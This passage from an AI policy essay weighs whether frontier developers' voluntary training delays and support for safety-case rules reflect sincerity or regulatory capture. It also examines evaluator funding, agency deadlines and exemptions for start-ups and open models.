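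It is less clear that delays need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. If it can, the agencies could publish guidance and Congress would not need to act. A statute would give companies more certainty but would also make it harder for customers to win damages when an agreement had less to do with safety than the companies claimed.

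### Voluntary delays as evidence of motive

The companies' defenders can point to steps that no law required. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. When the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson cited one of those pauses.

A delay that hurts a company is better evidence of its sincerity than a speech. This is true even if Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as Lifland estimates, because the evidence of sincerity is how much Anthropic gives up.

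Anthropic's sacrifice is hard to measure because the company also benefited from the delay. Its shares rose on the news, and a reputation for caution may attract customers and make legislators more willing to listen. A delay would make a company's warnings more believable if it wanted strict rules to burden its rivals, but a company that wanted weak rules could also use the delay to argue that it doesn't need a law.

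Supporting a law that would make the delay compulsory is stronger evidence against the second motive, because the company could not then resume whenever it liked. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one. OpenAI has called for safety cases during training but has so far been more cautious about letting a state enforce that kind of duty. An offer to slow down only if competitors do the same is weaker evidence, because the company gives up nothing until they agree. Lawfare quotes a leading company that made such an offer. The condition is reasonable, though, because a company that stopped alone might lose its place to a less careful one.

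### What the charge means for safety-case duties

A duty to produce a safety case can be a good rule even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. The meatpackers wanted inspection to restore their sales, and the inspectors still condemned diseased meat. But a company's interests are a reason to examine the parts of the duty that the company could shape to its own advantage.

Leading developers could shape the standard that a safety case must meet, because if regulators ask them what good evidence looks like, they may describe what they already do. Keeping the duty goal-based would leave challengers free to use cheaper methods, but officials would need enough technical staff to judge those methods. Such staffing is also one of the main remedies that Wei and colleagues recommend. One of their interviewees thought that outsiders most needed access before officials had written a first draft,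 because the draft largely fixes the terms of the later debate. Even regulators who are free of industry influence may find it easier to trust a familiar company, as the FDA did with drug makers.

Evaluators who depend on developers for their fees have a reason to be lenient. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for auditors. A regulator could provide it by charging all developers and choosing the evaluators itself, and it could set the charges by revenue. Suppose a leader with $30 billion in revenue and a challenger with $600 million each need a $5 million evaluation. If they split the $10 million total by revenue, the challenger pays about $200,000 and the leader about $9.8 million. A leading company that supported this arrangement would be hard to accuse of using evaluations to shut out rivals. Anthropic's leaked draft did not include independent funding, evaluators chosen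 by a regulator, or charges based on revenue.

The government could also do the evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested this in its critique of OpenAI's blueprint, which assumes that a new industry of private assessors will appear. With only about five frontier developers, government staff might be faster and more independent. But OpenAI's plan would not let the federal evaluator block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. If the agency had enough staff for three evaluations a month and five models arrived together, developers could release the other two unchecked. A company that wanted weak oversight would therefore only have to lobby against the agency's budget.

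Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that a model should go on sale by default if the agency's deadline passes without a decision. Otherwise, officials could delay a model indefinitely without giving a reason, which would hurt small developers most. A better compromise might be to let the agency extend the deadline once, for a published reason, and to have it review small developers' models first.

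The same article recommends giving officials the authority to update their criteria as the technology changes. Without that authority, the requirements of a safety-case duty would stay fixed, but an agency could use it to tighten them in ways that favor the leading companies. Such favoritism would be easier to spot if the agency had to publish each proposed change, along with the companies' comments and an estimate of the cost to developers of different sizes.

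Exemptions deserve the same scrutiny. Start-ups have a good claim to one while their models are weak, but the claim depends on what the models can do, not on who made them. A leading company that asks for an exemption for its internal models should have to explain why they are less dangerous than the models it sells. The developer of an open model should have to justify an exemption in the same way, even if a longtime critic of regulatory capture requests it on the developer's behalf.
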